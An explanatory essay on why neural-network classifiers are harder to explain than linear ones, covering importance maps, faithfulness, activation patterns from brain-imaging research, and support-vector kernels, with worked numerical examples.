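# Why neural-network classifiers are harder to explain than linear ones, and whether importance maps show how they decide

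## Classifiers, explanations and importance maps

A classifier is a computer program that takes in a list of numbers, called features, and outputs a class, such as spam or not spam, cat or dog, tumour or healthy tissue. The features of a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels. Those of a hospital patient might be age, blood pressure and blood test results. Programmers choose the general form of the rule that leads from the features to the class, and a training procedure sets the numbers in that rule using examples whose class is already known.

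A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold, so the whole rule can be written as a list of weights and a threshold. A neural network runs the features through several rounds of weighted sums with a nonlinear step in between, and it can have millions of weights. Anyone with the file can print out those weights, but they explain very little about how the network classifies.

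Importance maps are meant to make up for this. An importance map, also called a saliency map, heatmap or feature attribution, is a picture or list that gives each feature a score for its part in the classifier's output. For example, a radiologist might see a scan with a bright patch over the tissue that supposedly led the network to output "cancer". Researchers disagree about whether the patch shows how the network decided, partly because they use the word "explain" for different things.

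### A classifier with four pixels

Students of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, meet the linear classifier through an image of only four pixels, with brightness values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The classes are cat, dog and ship. Each class has its own four weights and one added constant, the bias. For cat the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the bias is 1.1, which makes the cat score

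0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The dog weights (1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0, with a bias of 3.2) give a score of 437.9, and the ship weights give 60.75. (The slides print 61.95 for ship, which omits the bias of −1.2.) The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, which is "dog". Each weight is how much the score changes when its pixel gets one unit brighter.

A classifier that only has to choose between cat and dog needs just one list of weights. Subtracting the cat weights and bias from the dog weights and bias gives weights of 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0 and a bias of 2.1. A positive total means dog and a negative total means cat; the total for this image is 534.7. Images whose total is exactly zero lie on the decision boundary. Johnson (2022), whose lecture slides use the same four pixels, also describes this geometrically, with each image as a point in space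 whose coordinates are its brightness values. The boundary of a linear classifier is a straight line for two pixels and a flat plane for three, and it is still flat for the 3,072 numbers of a small colour photograph.

Training sets the weights, starting from more or less arbitrary values and using a set of examples with their correct classes and a measure of error called the loss. A course page from Oregon State University describes the usual procedure for neural networks, which is to calculate how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Testing then uses examples that were not part of training, because a rule with enough adjustable numbers can do well on its training examples by memorising them. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation, in which they split the data into several parts,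 use each part in turn as the test set, and average the results. High accuracy on the test set means that the rule also works on new examples of the same sort, but it doesn't show which features the rule relies on.

Adding a row of units between the pixels and the scores turns the four-pixel classifier into a neural network. These units are called hidden only because they stand between input and output. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has a diagram of such a network with four inputs, five hidden units and three outputs. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the four pixels and then applies a nonlinear function to it. The common choice is now the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. According to the textbook's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, it has mostly replaced the older S-shaped sigmoid in hidden units. A ReLU unit with the cat weights above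 would output 0 for this image, and one with the dog weights would output 437.9. The three class scores are then weighted sums of the five hidden outputs. Each row of units is a layer, and a network with at least one hidden layer is a multilayer network.

The linear classifier has 15 adjustable numbers and the network has 43. That difference is modest, but the network's numbers are also harder to interpret. In the linear classifier, the first pixel has one weight for "dog". In the network it has five weights, one into each hidden unit, and none of them alone gives the pixel's effect on the dog score. The example network in Dive into Deep Learning's *Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, which sorts 28 × 28 pictures of clothing into ten classes, has 784 features and 256 hidden units. It has a little over 200,000 adjustable numbers, which is very small by present standards.

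### Why brain researchers classify voxels

Part of the argument about importance maps developed in brain imaging, where the features are voxels. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. A voxel is a small, roughly cubic piece of the scan, with its measured signal. In *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns*, each voxel measured 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres, and the classifier received each two-second snapshot of the brain as a single list of more than 40,000 numbers.

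The older way to analyse such data is to test each voxel separately for a response to, say, the sight of a face. Another way is to average the signal over a whole region. Both can miss information. If a face makes half the voxels in a region slightly more active and the other half slightly less, the average does not change, and each voxel's change may be too small to distinguish from noise. As *Decoding Semi-Constrained Brain Activity from fMRI* points out, voxels that fail a significance test individually may still carry information when considered together. A classifier can combine their signals. Researchers have used linear classifiers, support-vector machines and neural networks for this, which they call decoding or multivoxel pattern analysis.

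In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe an imaginary experiment. A volunteer in a scanner repeatedly views two striped patterns that tilt in different directions. The experimenters select N voxels in the primary visual cortex, so each viewing becomes a point in N-dimensional space, just as the four-pixel image was a point in four dimensions. They train a linear classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. If it beats chance, the activity patterns for the two tilts differ in some way that the classifier can detect.

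A map of the voxels a classifier relies on does not necessarily show where the brain processes tilt. Reading the map that way assumes that the brain uses the same information as the classifier, an inference Ritchie and colleagues object to. A linear classifier will use any difference between the two conditions, including differences that come from how voxels happen to sample the tissue, and the brain may not use those differences. Even a perfect account of the classifier would therefore leave open what the brain does with its signals.

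### Three questions in one word

Even with the brain set aside, a person who asks for an explanation of a classifier may want to know any of these things:

- which features carry information about the class in the data;
- which features this classifier's output depends on;
- by what computation the classifier gets from input to output.

A feature can carry information about the outcome without affecting a model's output, and the reverse is also possible. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index is correlated with waist size, so it can carry information about the outcome, but the model's output cannot depend on it because the model never receives it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable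 AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good classifier corrects for age, and its output depends on age even though age alone doesn't help predict who is ill. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

What an importance map should show depends on who is asking. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan wants to know about that bank's model, including its quirks. A biologist who has trained a model on gene activity to find which genes go with a response to a cancer drug does not care much about the model, since another one might fit the same data equally well. Chen and colleagues use these two cases to argue that a map can be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and that neither is the right aim in every case.

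Haufe and colleagues object that most maps aim to identify the features a model uses, while most uses of a map also require facts about the data. Suppose a hiring program gives the applicant's sex a non-zero weight. The program may exploit a link between sex and job performance in its training data. Or it may use the applicant's sex to subtract a sex-related distortion from another feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex overall. A regulator would want to know which, but the weight looks the same in both cases. The objection seems right whenever someone wants to use a map to judge or change something in the world. It has less force for the loan applicant, who wants a different output from the bank's model and needs to know only what changes it.

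An importance map can show which inputs mattered without showing how the classifier combined them. Suppose two pixels both have the value 2 and the output is 4. The classifier may have added or multiplied them. A map that divides the credit equally, 2 and 2, fits both rules, but if both pixels had the value 3, adding would give 6 and multiplying would give 9. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between methods that score inputs, which identify the inputs that matter, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts to explain the computation in between. They also point out that two models can behave identically but compute their outputs in quite different ways. A map that uses only inputs and outputs could not distinguish such models.

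An importance map therefore answers at most two of the questions directly, the one about information in the data and the one about what the output depends on. One score per feature cannot describe a computation. Even for these two questions, there is dispute over how well maps answer them. The part a feature played is undefined until someone decides what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on such assumptions.

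Karimi (2026), in *Position*, divides explanations differently, into those about the data ("what?"), the model ("how?") and one decision ("why, or why not?"). The "how" category includes both feature scores and internal mechanisms, which makes it too coarse for judging importance maps, because one of the disputes is whether a list of scores reveals a mechanism. The "why" category introduces the distinction between explaining one decision and explaining the whole classifier, which also applies to the other questions.

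### One decision or the whole classifier

A global explanation describes the classifier as a whole, while a local explanation describes its output for one input. The two can differ greatly even when both are correct, as the four-pixel example shows. The cat-against-dog weights were 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0, so in a global map the third and fourth pixels tie for the largest absolute weight. Multiplying each weight by its pixel's brightness gives a local map, and amounts to comparing the image with an all-black one. The contributions are 72.8, 415.8, 48 and −4. The second pixel supplies most of the total, and the fourth supplies almost nothing because it is nearly black in this image.

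For a linear classifier, multiplying each weight by the input's value for that feature turns a global explanation into a local one. This does not work for a multilayer network, because the effect of brightening a pixel depends on the other pixels. It may be large in one image, zero in another and reversed in a third. Most maps for networks are therefore local. Researchers can average many local maps into a global one, but a feature that raises the classifier's score in half the images and lowers it in the other half may then seem to have no effect, unless they average the absolute values of the importance scores.

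### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that much of the earlier literature had conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, usually because it agrees with what they expect. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An importance map doesn't show the computation itself, so it is faithful if its scores correctly show what the output depends on. For example, if a network recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, which most viewers would think was a mistake. They would find a map that highlighted the hull more plausible, even though it would mislead them about how the network decides.

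Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the program reached it. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because nobody will question it as they would one that looks like nonsense.

Experts cannot judge whether a map is faithful, because if they already understood how the model worked, they would not need the map. Their approval measures plausibility instead. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that classifies texts and highlights words as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users will soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they learn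 that highlighted punctuation indicates an error, but the highlights are still a false account of what the output depended on.

Tests of faithfulness should not depend on human preferences. One such test is to erase the features with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. These tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model. It may also be too strict to label an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and a critic who searches enough will find an input where the omission matters. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether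 that is enough for its intended use.

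## What the weights of a linear classifier show

### One term per feature

In symbols, the score of a linear classifier with n features is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where x is the list of feature values, w the list of weights and b the bias. To explain why an input x scored higher than another input x′, subtract one score from the other. The bias cancels, which leaves

f(x) − f(x′) = w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + w₂(x₂ − x′₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ).

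The difference in score between two inputs is a sum of terms, one for each feature, and each term depends only on that feature. The weights are the same for every pair of inputs. In the cat-against-dog classifier, making the first pixel ten units brighter always raises the score by 13, whatever the rest of the image looks like. In this sense, the weights explain how a linear classifier decides. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts linear classifiers with neural networks, whose importance maps may look very different after a change to a single pixel.

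The terms still depend on the baseline x′, and two baselines can give different contributions that are both correct. If the baseline is a grey image whose pixels all have the value 100, instead of the all-black image, the four pixels contribute −57.2, 235.8, −152 and 196. The fourth pixel contributed little with the black baseline but now has the second-largest contribution, because it is much darker than the grey and darkness there counts towards "dog".

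The size of a weight also depends on the unit of its feature. If a hospital records height in metres instead of centimetres, the weight for height becomes a hundred times as large, but the terms and the scores stay the same. Comparing raw weights therefore makes sense only for features on a common scale, such as pixels.

### Features that only cancel noise

The weights show completely what the classifier's output depends on. Brain researchers have often wanted to use them to find where in the brain there is information about a mental state, assuming that voxels with large weights respond strongly to the experimental condition. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that a voxel can have a large weight without responding to the condition, or respond strongly and have a small weight. A surgeon who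 relied on a map of the weights might therefore cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

Their simplest example has two features. The first is the sum of a signal s, which differs between the two conditions, and a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second contains only the distractor, so x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size even though x₂ contains no signal and is a suppressor, like age in the blood pressure example. Two non-zero weights here prove only that at least one of the features contains the signal.

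The same thing can happen with features from different times. Suppose a classifier receives brain activity from before and after a stimulus. It may do best by subtracting the earlier activity from the later, which gives the earlier activity a large weight. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the brain carried information about the stimulus before it appeared.

In another of their examples, the suppressor has a positive weight that is larger than the weight of the informative feature. The average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is 0 in both. Around these averages the features vary with the covariance matrix

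Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The variances of the two features are 1.02 and 0.15. Their covariance is −0.30, which means that x₂ tends to be low when the noise in x₁ is high. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. (With these averages the second figure should be exactly zero, so the 0.04 is presumably chance variation in the simulated data.)

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a standard way to set the weights, and it is optimal when both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. Its formula is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the lists of class averages. Here μ₊ − μ₋ is (3, 0) and the determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

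w = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3),

which is proportional to (1, 2). The uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one, and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

The weight of 2 on x₂ comes from the noise. For any value of x₂, the expected noise in x₁ is −0.30/0.15 = −2 times that value, so adding 2x₂ removes the predictable part. This reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42, while the class averages remain 3 apart. If both classes are equally common and the threshold is zero, using x₁ alone misclassifies about 7% of cases, while using x₁ + 2x₂ misclassifies about 1%.

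### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a classifier a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to the condition behind them. A forward model runs in the other direction and describes how each measurement arises from a signal plus noise. If ŝ = w·x is the classifier's score without the bias, and every feature has an average of zero, the matching forward model is

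x = aŝ + ε,

where ε is noise that is uncorrelated with the score. The list a is the activation pattern. It has one number for each feature, which shows how strongly the feature varies with the score.

The pattern can be derived from the weights. Because ε is uncorrelated with ŝ, the covariance of x with ŝ is a × Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the features, the same covariance is also Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data. Therefore

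a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ).

For the weights (1, 2), multiplying by the covariance matrix above gives

Σw = (1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0),

which is proportional to (1, 0). The suppressor has disappeared. That matrix describes the variation within each class. Pooling two equally common classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, and the product becomes (2.67, 0), which is still proportional to (1, 0). The heartbeat example also gives (1, 0), provided that the signal and the distractor are uncorrelated.

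Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated data sets, each with 64 features arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor was in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression, another type of linear classifier, on each data set. Its weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the activation patterns. The weights were also large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and were so consistent there that they would have passed a significance test.

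Haufe and colleagues found a similar contrast in real recordings when they extracted rhythms from the electroencephalogram (EEG) of a person resting in a car with closed eyes. A single electrical source in the brain accounted for each activation pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. For the weights that extracted the same rhythms, the best-fitting single source reached correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

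An activation pattern describes the data better than the weights do, but it is less informative about the classifier. If the sensor for x₂ broke, the classifier would make more errors, but nobody could predict this from the pattern (1, 0). For LDA, the covariance matrix cancels its own inverse, so the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages. As Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher could get the same map by comparing the classes one feature at a time. In their simulation, the covariance of each feature with the class recovered the signal as well as the patterns did.

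A pattern does not show causal effects either, as *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) warns in applying the method to bone scans. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives an example in which y is a cognitive score and the features are two brain connections. One connection measures y minus head motion, and the other measures head motion alone. Their sum is exactly y, so both have a weight of 1. The pattern gives the motion connection a value of zero only if motion is unrelated to y. If people with lower scores move more in the scanner, the value is not zero, because the connection then carries information about y.

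### How penalties move weight between voxels

Brain data sets usually have far more voxels than scans, so researchers add a penalty for large weights during training to keep the classifier from just fitting noise. The penalty also affects how weight is divided among correlated voxels. If two voxels always have identical values, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) produce the same score for every scan, and more data would not help to choose between them. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is lowest for (1, 1), with a sum of 2 against 4, 4 and 34. An L1 penalty, also called the lasso, adds up the absolute values, so the first three pairs tie at 2.

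Real voxels are never quite identical, so noise breaks the tie. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that the lasso may then arbitrarily keep one of two equally informative voxels and give the other a weight of zero. A zero on the map therefore would not show that the voxel lacks information. The L2 penalty can mislead by spreading the weight instead. If 100 voxels carry the same signal, each gets a hundredth of the weight, so a large informative region may look weaker than a single voxel elsewhere. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting only a classifier's accuracy in a given region, not its weights.

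Penalties also affect the weights of suppressors. An L2 penalty of strength λ adds λ to each variance before LDA inverts the covariance matrix. In the two-feature example, the weight of x₂ divided by the weight of x₁ becomes 0.30/(0.15 + λ). The ratio is 2 without a penalty, 1 when λ is 0.15 and about 0.26 when λ is 1. As λ grows, the weights come to resemble the difference between the classes because the classifier cancels less of the noise.

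This probably explains why penalised weights did better in the 64-feature simulation, with correlations of 0.65 for L1 and 0.76 for L2. They still showed the false spot in the upper right corner, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a short list of non-zero weights does not mean the signal is present in only a few places. A penalty can also slightly distort the activation pattern. For the weights (1, 1), the pattern is proportional to (1, −0.05), so x₂ now seems to carry a little information about the class.

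### How often uninformative features get large weights

These examples prove that weights can mislead, but not that they usually do. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe and colleagues chose cases with a weak signal and a lot of noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda ran their own test on real brain noise, using five minutes of recordings from 38 usable electrodes inside the skull of one resting epilepsy patient.

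Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda divided the recording into trials of two made-up conditions, A and B, and kept 60 A trials and 56 B trials after cleaning. They added an artificial response to the A trials, so they knew which electrodes carried a signal. They varied the number of these electrodes from 2 to all 38, and the strength of the response from 1 to 8 times the noise. For each combination they trained a support-vector classifier and a variant that groups the features by electrode and favours using few groups.

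The cosine of the angle between the list of weights and the list of added signal values measures how well they match, and is 1 when the lists are proportional. The average cosine for the support-vector classifier was 0.66 across individual time points and 0.84 across electrodes, compared with 0.58 and 0.72 for the variant. Uninformative electrodes ranked above informative ones mainly when the signal was weak, and in most cases were unlikely to reach the top ten. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong.

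The electrode figures somewhat overstate how well the maps match the added signal. To get one number per electrode, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda averaged the absolute values of the support-vector weights, and the added signal was never negative either. Two lists without negative numbers have a fairly high cosine even if they are otherwise unrelated. The study also used only one patient and placed the signal on randomly chosen electrodes, whereas the simulation by Haufe and colleagues had a strong distractor that overlapped with the signal.

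Even so, the objection has some merit, and the two sets of results are compatible. Weights are a reasonable guide to the signal when it is strong compared with the shared noise. But researchers have most reason to use a classifier when the signal is weak. At the lowest signal strengths in this study, the classifiers could still perform better than chance while the separate tests found little. The weights were also least trustworthy at those strengths. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that it is hard to know which situation a real data set is in.

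### Whether the same weights come back

Weights can also change from one sample to the next. LDA weights depend on the inverse of the covariance matrix, which has about 800 million distinct entries for 40,000 voxels, and small errors in estimating those entries can change the weights greatly. Haufe and colleagues report that the weights often differ considerably even between data sets from the same person in the same session, while the activation patterns stay relatively stable.

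Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, argue that small samples limit the use of activation patterns too, because the covariance matrix is then hard to estimate. This problem seems less serious for a classifier with a single score, because the pattern then requires only the covariance of each feature with the score, which is 40,000 numbers instead of 800 million. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* describes this shortcut for brain connections. The pattern will still be poor if the classifier is poor.

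Linear methods may need hundreds of participants to find correlations that hold in new people. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* applied canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of brain measures that correlates with a weighted sum of behavioural measures, to data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. With fewer than 213 participants, the correlations in people outside the training sample were not distinguishable from zero, and at least 487 participants were needed for them to exceed the correlations from shuffled data. These figures apply to the correlations, not the weights, but weights are hardly worth interpreting if they predict nothing in new people.

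Researchers can check stability by training the classifier on different subsets of the participants and correlating the weights, as *Data-driven biomarkers outperform theory-based biomarkers in predicting stroke motor outcomes* does for models of stroke recovery. But stable weights can still be misleading. Kia and colleagues divide the interpretability of a brain map into reproducibility, which is whether new data produce the same map, and representativeness, which is whether the map matches the true effect. The false spot in the 64-feature simulation was highly reproducible but did not represent the signal. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* likewise treats low variance in the weights as necessary but not sufficient for finding the connections that matter.

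### Linear classifiers with thousands of features

Even if the weights are stable and nobody mistakes them for facts about the brain, there may be too many of them to understand. Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. One meaning of "interpretable" is that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about eleven hours to work through a linear classifier with 40,000 voxels for a single snapshot of the brain. A compact neural network could take less time.

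Another meaning is that each feature and each weight makes sense on its own. This is not true when programmers compute the features from the raw data with elaborate formulas, which linear models often need to match the accuracy of networks. A network can usually take the raw data, so at least its inputs are familiar. Even ordinary features can have confusing weights. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk in which vaccination may have a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination could appear to increase the risk simply because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

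Lipton's argument is about what a person can take in. A computer can still easily answer questions about a large linear classifier. Take the question of how few pixels of the four-pixel image must be blackened to turn "dog" into "cat". The total was 534.7, and the three positive contributions were 415.8, 72.8 and 48. Blackening those pixels in that order lowers the total to 118.9, then 46.1, then −1.9, so the answer is three. The same method works for 40,000 features, since the computer only has to sort the contributions and remove the largest first. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so sorting them once may give the wrong answer.

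*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering questions about its models' outputs takes less computation. By this definition, linear models are provably more interpretable than neural networks, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

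## Support-vector classifiers and the effect of kernels

A support-vector machine (SVM) can be as easy to explain as any other linear classifier or nearly as hard as a neural network, depending on its kernel, the function it uses to measure how similar two inputs are.

### The widest gap between two classes

If a straight line can separate two classes of training examples, many slightly different lines can too. An SVM picks the line that is farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That distance is the margin, and the nearest examples are the support vectors. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf describes them as the borderline cases that are hardest to classify.

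Suppose one class contains the points (3, 3) and (5, 4), and the other contains (1, 1) and (0, 1). The support vectors are (3, 3) and (1, 1), and the boundary runs halfway between them, where x₁ + x₂ = 4. The score is

f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2,

which is 1 for the first support vector and −1 for the second. Deleting (5, 4) or moving it further away would not change the boundary.

Real classes usually overlap, so an SVM allows some examples inside the margin or on the wrong side, with a penalty that the programmer sets. These examples are also support vectors, and there can be many of them. On a conference poster, *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2010) report an SVM that distinguished left-hand from right-hand finger tapping in brain scans with 99.1% accuracy. On average, 64 of its 80 training scans were support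 vectors.

### A score made of similarities

The score of an SVM can also be written as a comparison with its support vectors s₁, s₂ and so on:

f(x) = α₁k(x, s₁) + α₂k(x, s₂) + … + b.

Here k is the kernel, and training determines the coefficients α, which are positive for support vectors of one class, negative for those of the other, and zero for all other training examples.

The linear kernel multiplies two inputs feature by feature and adds the products, so k(x, s) = x·s. In the example above, the coefficients are 0.25 for (3, 3) and −0.25 for (1, 1). A new point (4, 2) has a similarity of 18 to the first and 6 to the second, so its score is 0.25 × 18 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 1. The weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same result. This works for any number of support vectors, because

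α₁(s₁·x) + α₂(s₂·x) + … = (α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + …)·x = w·x.

With a linear kernel, the sum over support vectors reduces to one list of weights, and the support vectors are no longer needed. A linear SVM is as readable as any other linear classifier, and its weights can mislead readers about the data in the same ways. According to Weiskopf, most brain-imaging studies use this kernel.

With a nonlinear kernel, the sum generally does not collapse into one weight per feature. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

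k(x, s) = exp(−‖x − s‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The number σ sets how quickly it falls. Even a single feature has no fixed weight here. If a support vector with a positive coefficient has the value 2, raising the feature from 1 to 2 raises the score, but raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it again. With many features, the effect of changing one of them also depends on how close the others are to each support vector.

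### Who gets the weight of a product

The quadratic kernel is easier to take apart. It squares the linear kernel, which for two features gives

(x₁s₁ + x₂s₂)² = x₁²s₁² + 2x₁x₂s₁s₂ + x₂²s₂².

An SVM with this kernel is a linear classifier whose features are the products x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² instead of x₁ and x₂, with one weight for each product. A scan with 100 voxels has 5,050 such products, and a scan with 40,000 voxels has about 800 million. The computer doesn't have to list them, since it can compute x·s and square the result.

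Products allow the SVM to learn rules that no linear classifier can. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, and the class is "exactly one of the two is 1", which computer scientists call XOR. For any weighted sum, the scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same total as the scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first pair therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the second pair are both below it. Adding a product solves the problem:

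x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. The quadratic kernel supplies all three terms, because 0 and 1 are equal to their own squares.

An importance map has only one score for each feature, so the −2 has to be divided between the two features. For the input (1, 1), an equal split gives each feature a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Assigning the whole −2 to the first feature gives scores of −1 and 1. Both maps add up to the correct output of 0. The equal split treats the two features alike, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the resulting map is a poor guide to what the output depends on, because it is blank even though switching off either feature would change the class.

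It is also unclear how much weight belongs to the product, because that depends on how the features are coded. If their values are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the rule becomes −x₁x₂ (positive for "exactly one"), with no separate terms for the two features. The classifier makes the same decisions, but a reader would conclude from the 0/1 formula that each feature has an effect of its own, and from this one that neither does.

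*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) divides credit among features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features could be added. The method applies to kernels that multiply together one factor per feature, such as the Gaussian kernel, and it removes a feature by setting its factor to 1. Suppose the factors for one support vector are 0.5 and 0.8, so the similarity is 0.4. Adding the first feature before the second changes the similarity from 1 to 0.5, and adding it after the second changes the similarity from 0.8 to 0.4. The average change is −0.45. The same calculation for the second feature gives −0.15, and the two sum to the full drop of 0.6, from 1 to 0.4.

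This algorithm can handle 1,000 features, while checking every subset of features handles only about 20 in 20 seconds. Its results are exact, but only for this meaning of "remove". A factor of 1 treats the missing feature as a perfect match with every support vector, which is impossible for a real value unless all the support vectors have the same value for that feature. Replacing the missing feature with values from other examples would give different scores, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a design choice.

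### Anderson and Oates's simulations

In *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis*, Anderson and Oates (2010) used artificial brain scans to argue that neither linear nor quadratic SVMs reliably show which voxels matter. Each scan was a grid of active and inactive voxels showing one of two types of pattern. Each type had two versions, one the negative of the other. Every voxel had a 5% chance of being in the wrong state.

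In the linear experiment, each scan had 25 voxels, and one version of each type was four times as common as the other. Anderson and Oates generated 20 data sets of 80 scans and trained a linear SVM on half of each. Average accuracy on the other half was 80%, about the share of scans that showed the common version. They listed the ten voxels with the highest weights in each data set. Every voxel made the list between 2 and 12 times, and 22 of the 25 made it between 6 and 10 times. If the lists were random, each voxel would appear 8 times on average, and about 19 would appear between 6 and 10 times. The top ten from one data set was therefore nearly useless for predicting the top ten from another.

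Cross-validation did not remove the problem. Across ten overlapping training sets, 23 voxels reached the top ten at least once. The lists agreed more than random lists would (the standard deviation of the counts was 2.83, compared with about 1.55 by chance). But training sets that share most of their scans should produce similar weights, so this agreement is weak evidence that the weights would recur in new data.

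For the quadratic experiment, Anderson and Oates enlarged the scans to 100 voxels and made both versions equally common. Each voxel was then active in half the scans of either type, so no voxel carried any information by itself, and a linear SVM could do no better than guess. They expanded each scan into its 5,050 products and trained an SVM on each of 100 data sets, with 20 scans of each type. Every SVM was 100% accurate, but on average two of them shared only 101 of their 500 most heavily weighted products, and five shared only 0.81.

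An overlap of 101 is about twice what chance would produce, since two random lists of 500 out of 5,050 share about 50. It is also almost exactly the overlap expected if about 2,500 products were equally informative and each SVM's list contained a random 500 of them. On average, two such lists would share 100 products, and all five would share 0.8. The design of the patterns makes this plausible. If active is 1 and inactive is −1, the product of two voxels is the same in both versions of a type, because reversing both voxels leaves the product unchanged. The product differs between the types if exactly one of the two voxels does. If the types differ in half the voxels, 50 × 50 = 2,500 products are equally informative.

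This undermines Anderson and Oates's conclusion that the products with the highest weights are not the most informative ones. The overlaps suggest that nearly all of them were as informative as any product could be, and that the SVMs merely differed in which ones they weighted most heavily, as the lasso does with equally informative voxels.

Anderson and Oates also counted how often each voxel appeared in the top 500 products, and took the result as confirmation that the important voxels are unstable. Over 500 training sets, voxels appeared an average of 10.00 times per set, with a standard deviation of only 0.39 between voxels. The average had to be 10, because each of the 500 products contains two voxels and there are 100 voxels. The small spread is better evidence that all the voxels mattered equally than that the important ones are unstable. If they did matter equally, an even importance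 map would be correct, but it would not show that the information lies in pairs of voxels.

Anderson and Oates's warning about single training runs still holds, because a list of the top features from one run partly reflects chance in the sample. Weiskopf adds that erasing the most heavily weighted voxels may hardly reduce accuracy, because many weakly informative voxels can replace them. The product-weight problem also remains, because it does not depend on how Anderson and Oates designed the patterns.

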